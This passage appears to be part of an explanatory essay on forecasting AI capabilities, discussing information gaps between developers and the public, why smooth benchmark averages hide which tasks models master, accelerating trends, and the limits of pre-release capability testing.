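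The difference came largely from unequal access to information. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single step up. The unreleased models made that argument untenable. The public can therefore be surprised by an ability that a model's developers have known about for months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the report has not entirely closed the information gap.

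### What a smooth trend leaves open

A smooth rise in an average score doesn't show that AI progress holds no surprises, though people sometimes infer this. Suppose an index covers 100 tasks and models master exactly ten more each year. The index rises ten points a year in a straight line. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the first ten tasks, and the line would be the same whether they included drafting letters or breaking into computer networks.

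Forecasters can predict better than chance which tasks models will learn next. Models tend to acquire skills in a similar order, so a task slightly too hard for the best current model is a good candidate for the next one, a pattern used in item response theory. Such methods help with tasks that someone has already written down and tested, but much less with tasks that no model has come close to completing, and not at all with tasks that nobody has thought of.

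The trends have not been especially smooth either. Within three years, the growth rate of Epoch's index nearly doubled, METR's doubling time fell by about half, and OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall seven times as fast. In each case, a forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not reached the company's higher risk threshold for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The evidence on forecasting supports that doubt. A test can establish what the present model does under certain prompts, but a low score is weak evidence about the next model if that model has better pretraining or a new kind of reinforcement learning.

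Developers can rely less on forecasts if they test checkpoints during training and before anyone in the company uses them. This testing protects against a sudden change in an ability they have chosen to measure, but it does not help with abilities they did not anticipate. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain new abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".
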